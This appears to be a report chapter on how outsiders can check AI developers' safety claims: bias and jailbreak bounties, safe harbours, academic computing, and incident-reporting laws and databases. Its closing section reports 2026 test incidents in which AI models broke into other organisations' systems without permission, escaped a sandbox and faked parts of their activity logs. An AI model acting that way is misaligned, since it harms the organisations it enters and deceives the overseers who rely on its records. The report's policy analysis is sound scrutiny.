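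Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but Twitter laid off the team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, according to former members' posts collected by Gizmodo. Fortune (2023) also reports the layoffs, among cuts to AI ethics staff at several technology companies. The security bounty of X, as Twitter is now called, covers only faults that affect security, so an entry like Kulynych's would not qualify. It would not have qualified for Twitter's regular bounty in 2021 either, because the rules excluded bias reports.

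### What AI developers pay for now

The bounties that leading AI developers ran in 2025 and 2026 offered much more money, mainly for traditional security holes and "universal jailbreaks", which get a model to answer a whole range of dangerous questions that its developer has tried to block.

In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier invitation-only programme had led to a round with rewards of up to $15,000. OpenAI has run a series of bounties for biological risks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required one prompt that worked on ten test questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one that worked on five. OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

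OpenAI (2026) also opened a public safety bounty in March, mostly for problems with agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $7,500. OpenAI raised the maximum payout for its security bounty to $172,000 in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

| Bounty | What earns a reward | Top reward |
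|---|---|---|
| Twitter, August 2021 (Tech Brew) | Evidence of harm from one image-cropping algorithm | $3,500 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A universal jailbreak of safeguards against weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, August 2025 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, safety, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |
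| OpenAI, biology, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 or, until 27 July, GPT-5.5 | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, security, November 2026 (Pogorelec) | Exceptional critical security findings | $172,000 |

Bias has largely dropped out of these programmes. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty does not mention it, though the rules let OpenAI reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That would exclude many biases because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020, a real fault may have no ready fix. Jailbreaks are much easier to test for because the company can write the questions in advance and see whether the model answers them. The potential harm from a biological weapon is also so large that $50,000 for a warning is cheap. These are good reasons to pay for jailbreaks, but they don't explain why a company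 that can afford $172,000 for a security hole offers nothing comparable for evidence that its model treats some users worse than others.

Other organisations have tried to keep bias bounties going. Bias Buccaneers, a project described by OECD OPSI, involved companies including Microsoft and Twitter in its first bounty and hoped to hold at least two more in 2023. Humane Intelligence announced ten bias bounties with support from Google's charity arm. The first offered $10,000 in prizes and required entrants to build a tool to predict whether a prompt would make a language model produce errors or bias. Such a contest may train people and yield useful tools, but it is different from reporting a fault in a product to the company that makes it and getting an answer.

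The rules on entry and publication matter as much as the money if the aim is to let the public check a developer's claims. OpenAI's safety bounty is public, but its biology bounty admits only approved applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April 2026 rules, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The public can't learn much from the existence of a $50,000 prize without knowing how many people tried for it and whether anyone won. Keeping a working jailbreak secret is reasonable, since publishing it could help someone make a weapon, but OpenAI could publish those two facts without revealing any prompts. Twitter invited its winners to present their findings at DEF CON, though it had less to lose from publication because it was already abandoning the algorithm.

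### Permission to test

Outside a bounty programme, a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour may have to break the developer's rules to find it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that the terms of service of leading developers prohibited much independent safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or even being sued. Some companies suspended people who had reported flaws. A "safe harbour" is a developer's promise not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith. None of the seven leading developers whose policies the paper examined offered comprehensive protection.

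More than a year earlier, in July 2023, many prominent AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for safe harbours. They pointed out that people who test ordinary software for security holes already have safe harbours from companies, established customs for disclosure, and some legal protection from the US Department of Justice.

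Safe harbours are hard to design because a researcher and a criminal may send a model the same request. If a company promised to take no action against anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would claim it too. A company could approve researchers in advance, but then it would be choosing its own critics. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues were still asking developers and policymakers to introduce "targeted" safe harbours, which would protect only people who follow established good practice and would not leave a gap in legal liability.

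A bounty can serve as a small safe harbour because it permits tests within its scope, but the company sets that scope. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that lets vetted cybersecurity professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers face. The programme does not help a sociologist who wants to study bias in medical advice.

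### Computing power for academics

Even researchers with permission may not be able to afford the tests, so the 2020 report's tenth and last recommendation was that governments fund computing power for academics. Many academics had moved to companies, partly because the companies had more computers, which left fewer experts without a financial interest to check the companies' claims. Companies donate some computing time, but the amount depends on how well their business is doing. Brundage and colleagues preferred governments to buy computing time in bulk or build their own facilities, but conceded that the money might do more good elsewhere.

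They give four uses for it. One is for academics to build open alternatives to commercial systems, which anyone could then study. In 2020, academics seemed to need mostly computing power to do this, because companies published most of their research. It has since become harder. The Stanford researchers found that developers were keeping important facts about their most powerful models secret, including the training data.

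Academics could also run copies of commercial models on their own machines. Anyone can test a model remotely by sending it questions, but a local copy makes testing easier and may reveal problems that remote tests miss. Academics would need funding to run large models, which require many computers at once, and developers would have to release the models.

The third use is to have AI test AI. An automated tester can try thousands of approaches, learn from the answers and concentrate on the weak spots, but it needs a lot of computing power. It can test a closed model through the model's public interface if the terms of service allow it, and more funding would help.

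Lastly, academics could check companies' claims about how much computing power they used to train a model. Another team could try to repeat the training and see whether the figure is plausible. The team would need the company's method and data as well as the machines.

Governments have begun to act on the general idea. In January 2024 the United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models from public agencies and companies. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with a report due to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Both programmes have much broader purposes than checking companies' claims. The American pilot's early priorities included healthcare and the environment as well as safe and trustworthy AI. Even a safety project may develop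 a new training method without testing any company's product. The total size of such a programme is therefore a poor guide to how much checking it funds.

In most of these uses, access to the most capable closed models now seems to be a tighter limit than computing power. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Supporting a claim that a model gives fewer than 1 harmful answer in 100,000 takes about 300,000 requests, which would cost about $3,000 at an illustrative price of one cent each. Testing agents on long tasks would cost far more, but many universities could afford this simpler test. They would still need the company's permission to test with a representative sample of private user conversations, or to look inside the model to find out why it failed.

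## Reporting and sharing AI incidents

Outside testers can only find faults in the systems a developer lets them use. Some failures appear only in the developer's own test logs, internal tools and customer complaints. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues define an AI "incident" as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm, so near misses count. They want developers to publish case studies of their incidents and explain how they are preventing new ones. When one company discloses a type of failure, auditors and customers know to ask other companies about it.

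### Why companies keep quiet

Developers prefer to publish good news, which gives everyone else a skewed picture of the risks. Avin and colleagues call this a collective action problem. A company that reports an incident damages its own reputation, while its competitors learn from the report. It has even less reason to report if it doubts that they would report their own incidents.

Suppose two companies have each had an incident (the numbers are invented). Reporting it loses a company 3 points through bad publicity and gains the other company 4, because the other can avoid the same mistake. If both report, each gains 4 − 3 = 1. But each company is better off by 3 if it stays silent, whatever the other does, so neither reports and both end up with 0.

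Avin and colleagues suggest letting companies report anonymously to a trusted third party. If anonymity reduces the harm to a company from reporting from 3 to 1, each company would gain 3 if both reported, but either would still do better by 1 if it kept quiet. Anonymity alone doesn't solve this problem unless it removes the harm entirely. It may also be hard to achieve when there are only a few frontier developers and the victim can talk to the press.

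Another remedy is to show the reports only to companies that contribute. A company then does better by reporting if the other company reports too, because a silent company would miss the gain of 4. If the other company stays silent, the one that reports still loses 3. A company that thinks the other will report with probability p expects to gain 4p − 3 by reporting, so it needs to be more than 75% confident that the other will report. Anonymity helps a lot because it cuts the loss from reporting to 1, and the company then only needs to be more than 25% confident.

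If the authorities always discover hidden incidents, a penalty above 3 for staying silent makes reporting worthwhile regardless of what the other company does. If they discover only one in ten, the penalty has to be above 30. The example also leaves out the public. Two companies that shared reports only with each other would both gain, but their customers would still have no way to check the companies' safety claims.

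### How a reporting system works

The first step is to define an incident. A law needs a narrower definition than the 2020 report's, which would cover many of a chatbot's everyday mistakes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

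- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning broadly a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
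- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A developer must report an incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The initial report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later.

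Brundage and colleagues instead suggested that companies report to a neutral third party, which would sign a non-disclosure agreement with each company and remove identifying details from its private reports. This body or another organisation would run a searchable database, with encryption and passwords protecting the private incidents. A company may tell a neutral body things it would not tell a regulator, but the neutral body can't order it to fix anything.

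A reporting system has to protect confidential details and still publish useful information. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of these summaries, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and shows none filed. The office's page for submitting reports has no figures, so the public can't tell whether the office received any reports in the law's first eleven months.

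Someone also has to compare reports from different companies, since a fault that looks like an isolated accident at one may be part of a wider pattern. The 2020 report calls for dedicated researchers to do this. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports developers send, but a yearly summary of them may be too vague for anyone else to learn from.

Brundage and colleagues point out that even in a well-run system, regular reports show that a company finds and acknowledges some incidents, but not that it has disclosed all of them. Checking for omissions requires other evidence. For example, an auditor could compare the reports with the company's logs. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, and bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law.

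The law's penalty for failing to report applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their revenue for a year. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, which could well be less than the cost of bad publicity from reporting an incident. But a company would also have to consider how much worse the publicity would be if someone exposed a cover-up.

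### Other laws and schemes

SB 53 resembles what Avin and colleagues proposed, but its more direct source was an expert group, convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, that called for incident reporting in its June 2025 report. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI that also deal with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, requires developers to tell the state within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, while California allows 15 days. In both states, a company can delay the start of that period by being slow to investigate.

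In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice accept fixed deadlines:

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
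| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code can therefore cover a break-in that injures nobody, while SB 53 mostly excludes such cases. The Act has separate rules for reporting to national authorities about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Two other schemes create no legal duty to report. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, which could make reports from different countries comparable. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is close to the contributors-only arrangement in the example and has the same drawback, that the public doesn't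 see the reports.

### What the public databases contain

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, launched the AI Incident Database publicly in November 2020. Volunteers and contractors had built the pilot by hand from public information. A year later, Avin and colleagues described the database as an experiment that compiled public sources and reports from developers. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate organisation, now runs it.

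The database had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 added in three months, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The largest groups among the new entries were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Only 11 concerned AI agents and cybersecurity. Most entries seem to come from the news. Booth (2026) calls the database "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports" in *TIME*, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that it probably undercounts incidents for this reason. Developers' own reports, which Avin and colleagues hoped to encourage, appear to make up very little of the database.

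News coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. AI may have caused more harm as more people used it, but journalists also paid it more attention. The editors' choices also affect the counts. After seeing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, so the resulting cluster of entries is weak evidence of how common such videos are there compared with other countries.

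The OECD's incident monitor, which draws on news articles, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July. A hazard is an event that could lead to harm but has not done so yet. One recent entry is a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT, which many people would not call an incident. Neither total is a good estimate of how often AI systems fail. The databases can help disprove a claim that a product has never caused harm, but a company's absence from them is weak evidence that its products are safe.

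### The disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. Outsiders would struggle to find such incidents without help, and developers had obvious reasons to keep them quiet.

| Incident | Who found it or made the link | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face detected the break-in; OpenAI later connected it to its own tests | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
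| Three incidents with Anthropic's models, the earliest in April | Anthropic, by searching its old test records | Anthropic announced them on 30 July |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test | The institute reported it on 4 August |
| An earlier OpenAI incident, in May | Reuters connected it to OpenAI | Reuters reported it months later |

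KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the Hugging Face case, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the one in May. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the dates of its own announcement and the British one. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own by 9 September. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

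California's law, SB 53, did not produce these disclosures. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or OpenAI's incident in May. Most of the law's definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

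The official's conclusion is less certain for the fourth definition, on deception. The law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so it may not cover OpenAI's test, which was of its models' hacking skills. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception, but whether it also showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment, which SB 53 leaves first to the developer.

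Broader definitions would not have led Anthropic to report its first three incidents much sooner. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it does little if companies have no duty to search their records. Anthropic did not start looking until OpenAI's announcement. It then reviewed 141,006 test runs and, as Willison (2026) notes, found three incidents involving six of them. Anthropic published the results nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, but at least three months after the earliest incident.

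The same sequence is good evidence that sharing incidents works as Brundage and colleagues hoped. OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search for the same problem and find it. It may also have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its incidents, because it could present them as part of an industry-wide problem. But OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose, since Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and other people might have worked out where it came from.

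Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose which questions to answer. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to records for 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

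In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers might have had incidents even though they had disclosed none. Meta and Google confirmed incidents within about two months. No one outside the companies knows how many other incidents there have been.

### Attempts to strengthen reporting

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the OpenAI incident. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim and had an interest in making it. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

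In November, California's government recommended expanding incident reporting, along with independent testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2020 report, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Her role doesn't show that the report influenced the recommendations. They would need legislation to become binding.

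Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. Google and Meta did not sign, so the promise does not bind two of the four developers whose models had entered outside systems during tests. Without a deadline, it will also be hard to tell when a signatory has broken the promise.
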